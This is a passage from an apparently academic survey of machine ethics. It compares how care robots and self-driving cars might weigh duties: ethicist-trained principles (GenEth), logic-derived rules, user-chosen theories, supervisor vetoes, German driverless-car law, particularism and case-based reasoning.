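Adding up the columns would give charging, reminding and seeking a task the same total, −1. But under the robot's principle, reminding comes first, because it is the only action that honours a commitment at this moment and nobody is at risk of harm. If two actions ranked equally under the principle, the robot could take either.

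### How far ethicists agreed

The Andersons tested four of GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a machine's choices with those of ethicists facing the same dilemmas. They asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent. A majority agreed with the system on every question, and all five did on 17 of them.

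About 60 per cent of the questions were cases from which the program had derived its principles. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of their 112 answers, or 85 per cent, and the lowest individual rate was 75 per cent. Anderson and Anderson call the result promising and suggest that clearer wording would raise agreement. Rewording might well help, but if the questions point more plainly to the features the program uses, the ethicists are less likely to notice a feature it lacks.

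The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health-care worker should accept a refusal or try again. Anderson and Anderson are less worried by this disagreement because people are unlikely to give such a sensitive decision to a machine, and the ethicists agreed more clearly about medication reminders. This distinction is less clear for the care robot, because its choice after the resident says no closely resembles the health-care worker's. That similarity is why the Andersons could use the principle from MedEthEx in EthEl.

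### Whose intuitions supply the answers

Even perfect agreement would only show that the program had reproduced what ethicists think. Hooker and Kim argue that ethicists' intuitions are a poor foundation, because an intuition is not an argument and irrelevant details can sway it. In 2011, the Andersons had already defended relying on ethicists, arguing that long and deep thought about ethics produces expertise and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of a dilemma.

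The evidence doesn't favour that defence. Hooker and Kim cite a review of ethicists' behaviour, but concede that it concerns whether ethicists live up to their beliefs, which bears only indirectly on their intuitions. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites more direct studies, which found professional ethicists' judgements as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. Training on a consensus should remove errors that only some ethicists make, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

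Anderson and Anderson's better defence is that the cases a robot meets are mostly easier than the ones philosophers argue about. They think we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other, and they would not let machines decide cases on which ethicists disagree. The defence seems plausible for a robot that must choose between charging its batteries and delivering a reminder. Their test gives it some support, but five people are too few to establish a consensus among ethicists.

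The ethicists' judgement also enters before the verdict, when somebody has to decide that notifying the nurse scores −2 on autonomy. The program can't check this score. Hooker and Kim looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for a reason why notifying violates a patient's autonomy and found only the authors' expert opinion. If notifying doesn't violate autonomy at all, nothing in the comfort case counts against calling the nurse.

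They also object that the scores would have to depend on how many people benefit. Suppose a company could please ten thousand shareholders by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. To rule this out, they argue, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, though −2 would be enough if there were one shareholder. This objection assumes that the system adds scores, which it doesn't. A clause can require that an action be no more than 1 point worse on autonomy, whatever the benefit. But a learned principle has such a limit only if the training cases produced one. The second of the three clauses for the refused tablet has no such limit, so a benefit of 3 points would justify any violation of autonomy.

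### Principles from logic

Hooker and Kim would rather derive principles from the requirement that a person's reasons be coherent. They start from the idea that every action has reasons, so anyone who acts has a plan of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". If the reasons justify the act for one person, they must justify it for everyone in the same position. In their account, the machine has no obligations. The programmer is the agent, and may give the machine only rules that a person could ethically give it.

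A plan must pass three tests. The generalisation test asks whether the reasons would survive if everyone acted on them. For an agent *a* with conditions C and action A, the plan passes only if

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

which means that *a* can rationally believe it physically possible to have these reasons and do the act while everyone with the same reasons does it too. Suppose the robot's rule is to tell a reluctant resident that the doctor is watching, because he will then swallow his tablet. If every robot lied whenever a lie would work, residents would stop believing robots and the lie would no longer work. The rule fails.

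The autonomy test forbids a plan that interferes with another person's ethical plan. Hooker and Kim give the example of a man who means to cross the road if no car is coming. Pulling him back from an empty road interferes with his plan, but pulling him out of the path of a car doesn't, because he never planned to cross in front of one. Finally, the utility test requires the plan to produce at least as much expected good as any alternative that passes the other two tests.

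They apply this to the comfort tablet and reach the opposite conclusion from the Andersons. The resident may prefer that the nurse not know, but that preference isn't a plan, and telling her doesn't stop him from doing anything he intends to do. Telling her would also do him some good, so the utility test supports it.

Hooker and Kim then change the case so that a resident who refuses medicine loses certain privileges, which means that notifying the nurse could interfere with his plans. They would allow the notification if he gave informed consent when he moved in, because he would then know that his plans depend on taking the medicine. The home would have to discuss the rule with him properly, and he would need realistic alternatives to agreeing. The suggestion is useful whatever one thinks of the logic, because it gives the resident a part in weighing the case beforehand.

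Kim and colleagues develop the approach by separating ethics from fact. They use the three principles to derive a "test proposition" for each rule, then use observation to check whether it is true. For example, a rule might tell ambulances to use their sirens whenever this would shorten the journey. It passes only if sirens would still clear the road after every ambulance used them on every trip. Surveys of drivers, or a machine-learning system trained on their behaviour, could answer that question without the machine taking its ethics from drivers.

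Hooker and Kim claim too much when they say they have removed all reliance on moral intuition, leaving people to judge only matters of fact. They do not analyse the concept of interference and assume that it is clear enough in practice. Yet people disagree about whether it wrongs a man to report his refusal to someone with authority over him, and defining autonomy by his plans settles the question against him. The utility test also needs a measure of how much good each option does, which brings back the problem of scoring comfort against a nurse's time. The logic does make these choices explicit, so a critic can see which definition to attack. Hooker and Kim do not compare their answers with ethicists' judgements, and their distrust of intuition gives them little reason to.

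### Leaving the choice of principle to the user

HERA is the reasoner that checks a model of each action against utilitarian or Kantian principles. Nallur, Dennis and colleagues explain in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* that it implements several ethical principles and lets the user choose among them. Before deciding which principle to install, a care home could run the same refusal under each one, which would show the staff whether their choice matters for that case.

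It wouldn't tell them which theory to choose. Nallur objects that HERA gives no insight into what a robot would do by itself when the principles conflict. If the manager selects the utilitarian principle in January, she has decided in advance how to weigh every refusal until she changes the setting, including refusals for which she would have preferred the other principle. If the robot asks her to choose each time, people are weighing at run time and using the principles only as advice.

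Nallur proposes storing the preferences of the people a decision affects and having the machine use the principle they prefer for that kind of case. His example is a telepresence robot, which carries a camera and screen so that relatives and carers can visit an elderly person remotely. A carer may need to see a patient who wants privacy. The patient could accept the camera in the lounge but refuse it in the bedroom, and the robot would follow a different principle in each room. This suits decisions that mainly affect one person. When the patient and the carer prefer different principles, someone still has to decide whose preference prevails.

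### What the supervisors have to do

Weighing in advance means that supervisors do most of their work before the robot's first round. For a system like GenEth, they have to list the robot's actions, name the duties, agree on scores and find enough cases on which ethicists concur. The program helps by suggesting the kind of case that would refine the principle. A doctor must enter the figures for each medicine. Hooker and Kim's approach needs fewer verdicts, but the programmer has to state the full reasons behind every rule and establish the facts that decide whether the rule passes. A home that uses HERA needs a model of each situation and has to choose a principle.

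In return, the supervisors get rules they can inspect. Anderson and Anderson stress that a principle written as clauses can be audited, and that each clause can be traced to the cases that produced it. If a nurse asks why the robot called her about a heart tablet, it can cite the clause on avoiding harm and the case behind it. She may think the ethicists were wrong, but she knows what to dispute. Anyone can find the fault about staying in lane by reading the five driving clauses, without putting a car on the road. People can also read the written constitutions of language models, although the model has to interpret them as cases arise.

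During the round, the supervisors have little moral weighing left to do. They answer the calls the robot makes under the principle and deal with whatever the principle doesn't cover. They also have to notice when circumstances change, because the principle won't reflect the change. GenEth finds contradictions between the cases people enter, but an outdated set of cases can still be consistent. Suppose the pharmacy switches to a version of the heart tablet for which a missed dose does its full harm in two hours instead of four. The robot should now call the nurse after one hour, but it will still wait two unless somebody changes the doctor's figure.

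## Whether deciding in advance changes what is right

The Andersons derived a principle for health-care workers and then installed it in a robot. That makes sense if a robot should do whatever a good nurse should do in the same situation. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) calls the general form of this assumption the Reduction to Acts Thesis and argues that it is false. Francis and Karhu think it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a person to do.

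According to the thesis, people may program a machine to take an action in some situation if and only if an impartial person may take that action in the same situation. Two situations count as the same when the available actions have the same morally relevant effects. The person has to be impartial because people might have special duties that a machine lacks, such as a nurse's duties to her own father.

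The argument for the thesis is that what someone ought to do depends on the effects of their options, so if a nurse and a robot have the same options with the same effects, the same option should be right for both. Francis and Karhu reply that today's machines have no obligations. A toaster "ought" to toast bread in the sense that one that doesn't is defective, but in that sense an autonomous weapon ought to fire at a civilian whenever an authorised officer tells it to. The programmers do have obligations, but instead of performing the action, they give the machine a disposition to perform it. A car programmed to brake hard for pedestrians may encounter none in its path, or several. Other people can learn about the disposition before the machine acts on it, and the programmers usually don't know whom it will hurt. Francis and Karhu base one argument on each of these facts.

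### When other people know the program

Imagine that a police department replaces its hostage negotiators with robots that respond to any kidnapping by immediately killing both the kidnappers and the hostages. The department publishes the program. Anyone who thinks of taking hostages now knows that he will almost certainly die, so probably nobody does it. Francis and Karhu think the department may well be permitted to program the robots this way. Yet if someone took hostages anyway, it would seem wrong for an officer to order a robot to kill everyone in the building. The benefit comes from publishing the program, and the officer's order comes too late to deter this kidnapper.

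The example depends on deterrence working nearly every time. Suppose each kidnapping involves three hostages, and one of them dies when negotiators handle it. The robots kill all three, so they save hostages overall only if they prevent more than two in three kidnappings. Francis and Karhu state such conditions explicitly for a more extreme example, a machine that destroys the world if anyone launches nuclear weapons at its owners. They think programming it is almost certainly permissible, provided rival states are certain to behave rationally and nothing can go wrong. No real government could meet those conditions. One hypothetical case can refute a thesis about all cases, but it gives little support to building such machines.

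Less violent policies can work in the same way. A care home might have its robot ask residents why they refuse a tablet and promise never to pass on their reasons. Residents who believe the promise admit things they would hide from the staff, such as having been drinking, so the robot can advise them better. Then one resident says he gives his sleeping pills to the woman next door. A nurse who heard this would have to tell someone. The home may still have been right to program complete secrecy, if enough other residents are safer because they told the truth. It could add an exception for danger to others, but residents who knew about it would tell the robot less.

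Francis and Karhu add that, for similar reasons, it can be wrong to program a machine to do what a person may do. Public attitudes could give a care home such a reason. In a small field study and four experiments with 2,150 participants in total, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues described a doctor ordering a human or robot nurse to medicate a patient by force. Participants were more accepting of the human nurse. They were judging the nurse's conduct, so the result doesn't test the thesis. But if residents are more afraid of a robot that uses force than of a human nurse who does, the program causes that fear from the day they hear about it.

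### When nobody knows who will be harmed

The other argument would work even if the program were secret. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have blood types A, B and AB and the same rare disease. The disease will reach stage A, B or AB with equal probability, and the same stage in all three patients. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A medical robot can then give a drug to all three patients or to none. The drug reverses the effect, so the patient who would have lived dies and the other two recover.

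| Stage | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

Each patient dies in two of the three rows without the drug and in one with it, so before anyone knows the stage, the drug cuts each patient's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3.

Suppose a doctor controls the robot and knows that the disease has reached stage A. If she gives the drug, she knowingly kills Ali, who would have lived, to save the other two. Francis and Karhu expect most people to reject this, including many who would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If the doctor can't find out the stage and has to decide at once, giving the drug seems permissible, because it halves everyone's risk.

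The staff who program the robot are in a similar position to the doctor who doesn't know the stage of the disease. Before the disease progresses, they must decide irreversibly whether the robot will give the drug once it has. Someone will know the stage by then, but the staff don't know it now, and the drug improves every patient's prospects. Francis and Karhu conclude that the staff may program the robot to give the drug, even though it would be wrong for a doctor who knew the stage to give it.

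The main objection rests on the Principle of Full Information, which the philosophers Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve proposed. If someone knows that they would rightly rank two options the same way whichever possibility turned out to be true, they should rank them that way now. The staff know that it would be wrong to kill Ali at stage A, Bianca at stage B, and Annabelle at stage AB, so they can predict the verdict without knowing the stage. On this view, their ignorance gives them no excuse, and they should leave the drug out of the program.

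Francis and Karhu first reply that the principle fits badly with the rest of common-sense morality. Most people think preventing one death is more important than preventing any number of headaches. But delivering aspirin puts more vehicles on the road, which is bound to kill a few people. Anyone who held both this view and the principle would have to stop delivering aspirin for minor pains, and few people would accept that. A defender of the principle could give up the view about headaches. Utilitarians already reject that view, but they would also let the doctor kill Ali, so for them the case is not a counterexample to the thesis.

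Their more direct reply divides the drug into three, each affecting only one patient. The doctor still doesn't know the stage. The case for giving Ali his drug is that it lowers his chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and does nothing to anyone else. It might kill him when he would otherwise have lived, but so might surgery for a cancer twice as likely to kill him as the operation, and a surgeon would be right to operate. The Principle of Full Information doesn't forbid giving Ali his drug, because it kills him at stage A but saves him at the other two, so the better option depends on the stage.

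The same reasoning applies to Bianca and Annabelle, whatever the doctor has already given the others. Francis and Karhu argue that if she may give each drug, she may give all three, which has the same effect as giving the original drug to everyone. A critic who answers that three permissible acts sometimes add up to an impermissible one would have to explain which patient should go without. If Ali and Bianca have had their drugs, withholding Annabelle's doubles her chance of death without helping the other two.

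The case is unusually simple because all three patients have the same chance of gaining and of losing. Care home staff usually know which residents are often confused and which refuse tablets every week, so a rule that improves the average resident's prospects may be bad for a resident they can identify.

Even equal prospects may not be enough to justify a program. Francis and Karhu mention an ambulance that never brakes for a pedestrian if stopping would cause more deaths among its patients than it would prevent, and a machine that kills healthy people for their organs. Either could improve everyone's chances beforehand, but most people would find both abhorrent. Francis and Karhu claim only that being in everyone's interest beforehand gives a program some justification, and they don't say how far the argument extends.

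### Whether a machine stands in for its programmer

The philosopher Johann Frick proposes a stricter standard, called the Decomposition Test. He divides a procedure into its causal stages and requires that what happens at each stage be justifiable to each person at that time. He counts a programmed machine as a surrogate for a human agent, so people can't avoid the requirement by handing the last stage to a robot. The medical robot would fail the test, because nobody could justify the drug to Ali once the disease had reached stage A.

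Frick supports the test with a case about a hundred children with paraplegia. A machine could choose ten of them by lottery, perform lethal experiments on them and use the results to cure the other ninety. He thinks it would be wrong to start the machine, even if every child would rationally prefer a 90 per cent chance of a cure to certain paraplegia. But he would allow a pill that offered each child the same odds. He distinguishes the two cases because the machine kills ten children after the lottery has identified them.

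Francis and Karhu change the case to test this explanation. In their version, a doctor presses a button that kills ten children at random, and researchers then experiment on the bodies, a use none of the children had objected to. At no stage does anyone sacrifice an identified child for the others, yet pressing the button seems just as wrong. They conclude that it is wrong because it kills children to use their bodies, and that Frick's test isn't needed to explain this. Their case weakens Frick's argument for the test but doesn't refute the test. He offers it only as a necessary condition, so a procedure can pass and still be wrong for another reason.

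They also argue that nothing needs justifying when the machine acts. Programming and deploying it were human actions, which people can justify or criticise, but there may be no human action at the moment of the killing. This argument holds for a machine that nobody can interfere with, but it is much less convincing when a supervisor is watching.

### A supervisor who can stop the machine

Francis and Karhu acknowledge the difficulty. On their view, it is right to program the robot to give the drug, and it seems right for someone who later knows the stage to stop the robot. They discuss anyone who could circumvent the program and don't mention an appointed supervisor. But it seems to follow that a supervisor with a veto may have to block what the staff were permitted to program.

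If the nurse is in the loop, approving the drug at stage A is hard to distinguish from giving it to Ali herself, whereas if she is on the loop, she only lets the robot proceed. Some people will think that allowing the robot to kill Ali is less serious than killing him, particularly since stopping it leaves two others to die. It is therefore less clear that she must intervene.

A conscientious supervisor can also destroy the benefit of the program. If she vetoes the drug with probability *v*, whatever the stage, each patient's chance of death at the outset is

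(1 − *v*) × 1/3 + *v* × 2/3 = (1 + *v*)/3

If the supervisor never intervenes, the risk is 1/3. If she always does, it is 2/3, the same as without the program. Three patients who could choose beforehand would therefore have reason to ask for a robot without a supervisor, although each would want her there if he turned out to be the one the drug would kill. The hostage robots have a similar weakness, because kidnappers who know that a decent officer can switch the robots off will expect her to do it and won't be deterred.

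Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to cases in which nobody can interfere later. If people foresee that they will stop the robot, programming it is pointless, and the reasons for the program are also reasons to prevent interference. They concede that there may be practical reasons not to prevent it. For a real robot those reasons are serious, because a supervisor who can't stop the robot from giving the drug when that would kill Ali also can't stop it when it has picked up the wrong vial.

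Francis and Karhu also consider whether the earlier decision changes what the supervisor may do. For example, someone might have to divide resources among ten people who can't consent to the division. An equal division gives each person 10 units, while an unequal one gives eight people 12 units and two people 5. If a fair lottery decides who gets less, each person can expect 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6 units. The resources could still be divided equally after the draw, but Francis and Karhu think people should respect the result. Similarly, a fair program might make it permissible to leave the robot alone, perhaps even for someone who didn't write the program, such as a nurse who inherits her instructions from a committee. But the lottery's losers get 5 units less than they would under an equal division, while Ali loses his life, so the nurse could reasonably doubt that the comparison covers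 her case. And if the program only permits her to stand back, she may still intervene, so the staff can't predict *v*.

A home could keep the veto but limit when the nurse may use it. She could stop the robot if it malfunctions or if something has happened that the committee didn't consider, but not merely because she now knows who will suffer a harm the committee accepted. Alternatively, the home could show her whether the robot is working properly but not whom the policy will harm, which puts her in the position of the doctor who doesn't know the stage. Both options make her job difficult. Under the first, she has to look at a man in danger and decide whether the committee overlooked cases like his or intended this result. Under the second, she has to work without the facts that would let her notice a mistake about him.

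### Rare cases and large fleets

A different argument against the thesis relies on the possibility that the hard case never arises. Francis and Karhu attribute it to Talbot and colleagues (2017), who suggest that the duty not to harm might weaken faster than the chance of harm falls, while the reason to help weakens in proportion to the chance of helping. It would be wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, but it might be permissible to impose a 0.01 per cent risk of death on someone for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing the headaches. If so, it would be permissible to program a machine to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, provided there was only a 0.01 per cent chance of its ever having to choose.

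Talbot and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars, which will very rarely have to choose between respecting rights and producing the best total outcome. Francis and Karhu answer that the premise is controversial and that a manufacturer doesn't program one car. If each car has a 0.01 per cent chance of meeting the case and the company sells 100,000, the chance that none of them meets it is

0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.000045

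or about 0.0045 per cent. The company should expect about ten such cases. An owner who chose the setting for one car could still appeal to the low probability, which has the odd result that 100,000 owners could each permissibly choose a setting that their manufacturer may not install.

The same arithmetic applies to the care robot, which meets twelve refusals a day, or 4,380 a year. If one refusal in 10,000 raises a conflict that nobody planned for, the chance of at least one such conflict in a home within a year is about 35 per cent. A company that supplies a thousand homes should expect more than one such conflict a day.

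Philosophers have tried other ways of adding risk to rules against harming people. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, discusses the proposal that an action is permissible if the chance that it violates such a rule is below some threshold. He objects that any threshold seems arbitrary. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the assumption that risk enters theories built on such rules by multiplying probabilities and values. He argues that people who can't be sure what they are able to do have different actions available than people who can, so their choice isn't just a discounted version of a choice under certainty. His view fits the idea that programming a car is a different act from steering it, but it doesn't determine what a manufacturer should install.

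### Planning how a car should crash

Engineers who program a car and staff who write a care home's rules have months to decide, so they can't plead panic as a driver can when a child runs into the road. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports the philosopher John Harris's view that decisions about life and death should come from slow, careful legal and moral deliberation. Harris therefore objects to surveys that ask people whom a car should hit, since they collect quick reactions to cartoons.

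Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that programming a car differs from deciding whether to divert a trolley. In the trolley cases, everyone knows who will die under each option, but people who program a car have to estimate how likely each outcome is and how serious the harm would be. Teachers also tell students discussing trolley cases to ignore who would go to prison, whereas anyone who decides how real cars behave in a crash has to deal with legal and moral responsibility.

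Planners also have options that the car lacks when a crash is imminent. Nyholm recalls the novelist Dorothy Allison's response to a puzzle about whether to send the only lifeboat to one person or to five. She thought the proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. An engineer can similarly make the car drive more slowly past parked vehicles, so that it can stop if a child runs out. Comparing only the car's last available manoeuvres would leave this option out, even if the thesis were true.

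Philosophers disagree about how often a car will have to choose between victims. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash won't have time for a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall argues that braking hard will always be safer than swerving if the car is working normally. If they are right, most of the moral weighing lies in deciding how fast the car drives and how much distance it keeps. Geoff Keeling replies that imaginary crashes can still clarify priorities, just as an idealised gas helps physicists even though no real gas behaves exactly like it.

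Even when people don't know who the victims will be, they aren't impartial if they know whether they will be inside or outside the car. According to Nyholm, surveys by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people want other people's cars to minimise total harm and their own car to protect its passengers. Someone who doesn't drive has less to gain from a rule that favours passengers, and someone who always walks alone has less to gain from one that spares the larger group. The patients in the medical case didn't differ in this way. The argument about unknown victims therefore supports crash rules less strongly than it supports the drug.

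Planners may also be unable to know some relevant facts in advance. Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm argue that a person whose recklessness caused the danger may have to bear more of the risk. A rule can allow for recklessness in general, but only a person or machine at the scene can find out who was reckless.

### The German rules

Germany has written part of the answer into law. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the government bill behind the 2021 law on autonomous driving, set out to move driverless cars from trials to regular operation, at first in defined areas. The rules are now in the road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which parliament last amended in May 2026. In that version, a driverless car needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three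 conditions:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important each is, and human life has the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics.

The last condition rules out a car that spares a young pedestrian by hitting an old one. It fits the argument about unknown victims fairly well, because an 80-year-old already knows that such a rule would count against him. But the prohibition doesn't depend on anyone's prospects. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) raises a concern about human dignity, which requires the state to treat all people as equal in worth and nobody as an interchangeable quantity. If the law accepts algorithms that decide over life and death, people could take this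 as approval of the idea that some lives are worth less. A driver who panics and swerves towards an old man expresses no such approval, whereas a legally authorised program applies to everyone.

The condition doesn't settle whether a car may hit one person to spare five, because the number of people in danger isn't a personal characteristic. The duty to reduce harm may favour hitting the one. The provision also doesn't define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether the car may take into account that someone ran into the road against a red light.

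The act also requires a supervisor, the Technical Supervision, who must be a natural person. She doesn't have to watch the car continuously. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it has to stop in as safe a place as possible, propose a manoeuvre and send her the data she needs to judge it. She may approve the manoeuvre only if the data let her assess the situation and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic. The act therefore settles part of the weighing between lives in advance and leaves some decisions about breaking traffic rules to a person at run time. Cars that hand control back to a driver come under separate provisions.

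She and the passengers can deactivate the car at any time, and it must then bring itself to a safe stop. If she specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, on the road or off it, the car must not carry it out and must stop instead. These rules seem to prevent most conflicts between an advance policy and a run-time veto, though that isn't their stated purpose in the act. When every way of avoiding a crash endangers somebody, the supervisor can try to stop the car, but she can't make it steer at one person to spare another.

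## Letting the machine weigh case by case

A care home that fixes the weights in advance assumes that a principle which fits the cases its staff considered will also fit the next resident. Moral particularists think this assumption will eventually fail, however long the staff work on the principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, they hold that the combination of an action's features in a particular context makes it right or wrong, and that principles play no part in determining this.

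### Whether a finished moral code could exist

Particularists start from the exceptions to moral rules. Killing is wrong unless it is in self-defence, but even then it is wrong if the defender uses far more force than he needs, and the list of exceptions may never end.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, departs further from fixed rules than Ross did. Ross thought that an overridden duty still counted in favour of doing it, whereas Dancy thinks the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Suppose a resident refuses his tablet while a nurse is standing outside his door. Her being nearby is normally a reason to call her, but if he refused because he is frightened of her, it is a reason not to. Changing the weight wouldn't fix a principle that counts her being nearby in favour of calling her, because here it counts against calling.

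Generalists, who think that principles determine what is right, reply that people can add the exception to the principle, as in "Call the nearest nurse unless the resident is afraid of her." Particularists answer that even when the amended principle gives the right verdict, the verdict is right because of the man's fear, not because of the principle. That may be true, but a care home would be content with the right verdict. Particularists also point out that centuries of moral philosophy have produced no principle that most philosophers accept, and suggest that there may be none to find. This is weak evidence, since philosophers disagree about particular cases too.

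Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith offer the strongest argument for principles. Two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some ordinary fact, so in theory someone could list every combination of facts that makes an action right. If the combinations had nothing in common, nobody could learn the word "right", because nobody could memorise an endless list. People do learn it, so there must be a common pattern, and a statement of that pattern would be a moral principle.

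Dancy replies that people can learn a word without finding anything common to all its uses. Children learn "bird" from typical birds, which fly and have feathers, and then extend it to penguins and bald chicks because they are similar enough. They could learn "right" the same way. If he is correct, a machine could also learn to judge cases from examples, but its supervisors would have no code to check it against. Even if the generalists are correct, they have shown only that a complete code exists, but a care home needs a written one.

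### Rules that can lose

The philosopher John Horty developed a logic for rules whose exceptions nobody has finished listing. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use it as the basis for a moral machine. Its basic unit is a default rule, X → Y, which makes X a reason to do Y unless a stronger reason defeats it. A complete theory consists of the facts of the case, a set of default rules and an ordering that gives some rules priority over others. For the refused tablet, four lines are enough:

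- δ₁: he refuses → accept the refusal
- δ₂: the tablet is heart medicine → notify the nurse
- δ₃: he is dying and has asked to stop treatment → accept the refusal
- δ₁ < δ₂ < δ₃

The robot also needs the information that it can't both accept a refusal and notify the nurse. When a resident refuses a vitamin, only δ₁ applies, so the robot accepts the refusal. When he refuses a heart tablet, δ₂ also applies and defeats δ₁, so the robot notifies the nurse. If he is dying and has asked to stop treatment, δ₃ defeats δ₂, so the robot accepts the refusal.

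More precisely, the robot looks for what Horty calls a proper scenario, a set of exactly those rules that apply, don't contradict the set's conclusions, and aren't defeated by a higher-ranked rule. If the staff had written δ₁ and δ₂ without ranking them, the heart tablet would have two proper scenarios, one for each rule. The machine that Baum and colleagues propose then picks one at random. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) defends this by comparing the alternative to Buridan's ass, which starved, unable to choose between two equal piles of hay.

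Horty's logic is a middle way, because it uses general rules but nobody has to complete the list before the robot starts work. The staff can use δ₁ and δ₂ for a year and then add δ₃ without rewriting either. A particularist will object that each rule still supports the same conclusion whenever it applies. Horty also has a version in which the ordering of the rules depends on further rules, so priorities can change with the context. The staff could use this version to represent the resident's fear of the nurse, but only after somebody had noticed that his fear mattered.

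### Reasoning from earlier cases

The Andersons' program turned ethicists' verdicts into a principle and then applied it. Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist, built two programs that work directly from cases. He developed the earlier one, Truth-Teller, with Kevin Ashley in the 1990s to compare pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell someone the truth. For each dilemma, a user enters the people involved, their relationships, their possible actions, and the reasons for and against telling the truth. The program matches the reasons in the two cases and marks any that the circumstances make stronger or weaker. It then selects the most important similarities and differences and writes a comparison.

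If two men refuse heart medicine, a program of this kind could report that both risk the same harm but only one is dying and has asked to stop treatment. A nurse could use that comparison to explain why she treated them differently.

McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, deals with engineering ethics. An ethics board of the American National Society of Professional Engineers publishes opinions on cases, citing the provisions of the society's code it relied on. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003), McLaren argues that these provisions are too abstract to apply by deduction, but that the board gives them content by connecting them to the facts of each case. A user enters a new case as a series of events in a restricted vocabulary. SIROCCO retrieves past cases with similar events, compares the best candidates in more detail, and suggests relevant provisions and opinions.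 In McLaren's tests, it did this more accurately than programs that searched the text of the cases.

The board decided the old cases, and the user decides the new one, because McLaren believes that reaching an ethical conclusion is a person's job. A robot at the bedside would need an extra step to turn the closest precedent into an action, and how it measured similarity would then determine how it weighed the case. If it gave more weight to a matching drug than to a matching state of health, it would treat the dying man like everyone else who had refused a heart tablet.

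### Looking back from each possible outcome

Precedents are less helpful when nobody knows how an action will turn out. For such cases, the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson suggests "hypothetical retrospection", which means imagining each way a decision could turn out and asking whether it would still seem defensible, given what was known at the time. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an algorithm. In the paper's simplest example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has an even chance of saving lives. The company could regret making the beauty product, because it missed the chance to save lives, but it would have no reason to regret the research even if it failed, because the risk was reasonable.

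Their main example is an old puzzle about a diabetic called Hal, who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house. The algorithm chooses a plan for him as follows:

1. It discards any plan that does worse than another on some moral theory or on cost and no better on the rest.
2. For each remaining plan, it lists every way events could unfold, with the probability of each.
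3. It records an objection to an outcome if, according to some moral theory, another plan could have turned out better and also had better prospects when Hal chose.
4. It cancels the objection if a higher-ranked theory favours the plan Hal chose.
5. It multiplies the number of objections to each outcome by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each plan and selects the plan with the lowest total, which Kolker and colleagues call its non-acceptability.

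Suppose Hal's next delivery is two hours away and he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour without insulin. If he waits, his chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin at once, there is a 60 per cent chance that both he and Carla live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies and a 10 per cent chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting −8.4. If these are the only two plans and total welfare is the only theory, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, because every outcome in which Hal waits and dies is open to objection. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 0, because it had the better prospects even if both of them die.

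If people add an absolute rule against theft, Hal waits if they rank the rule above welfare and steals if they rank it below. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice and ranking of theories to the stakeholders who must approve the system, such as its owners, regulators or the people it affects. Stakeholders who can't decide between two theories may rank them equally.

Kolker and colleagues also ran a longer version with ten-minute steps, in which Hal may be arrested on the way and can leave money for Carla.

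| How people ranked the theories | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare equal to Carla's | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and a ban on theft, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare equal to a ban on theft without compensation, both above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

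Kolker and colleagues say that non-acceptability partly recovers when Hal compensates Carla. But Carla's welfare also ranked lower in the last run than in the one before, so compensation may not explain the whole improvement.

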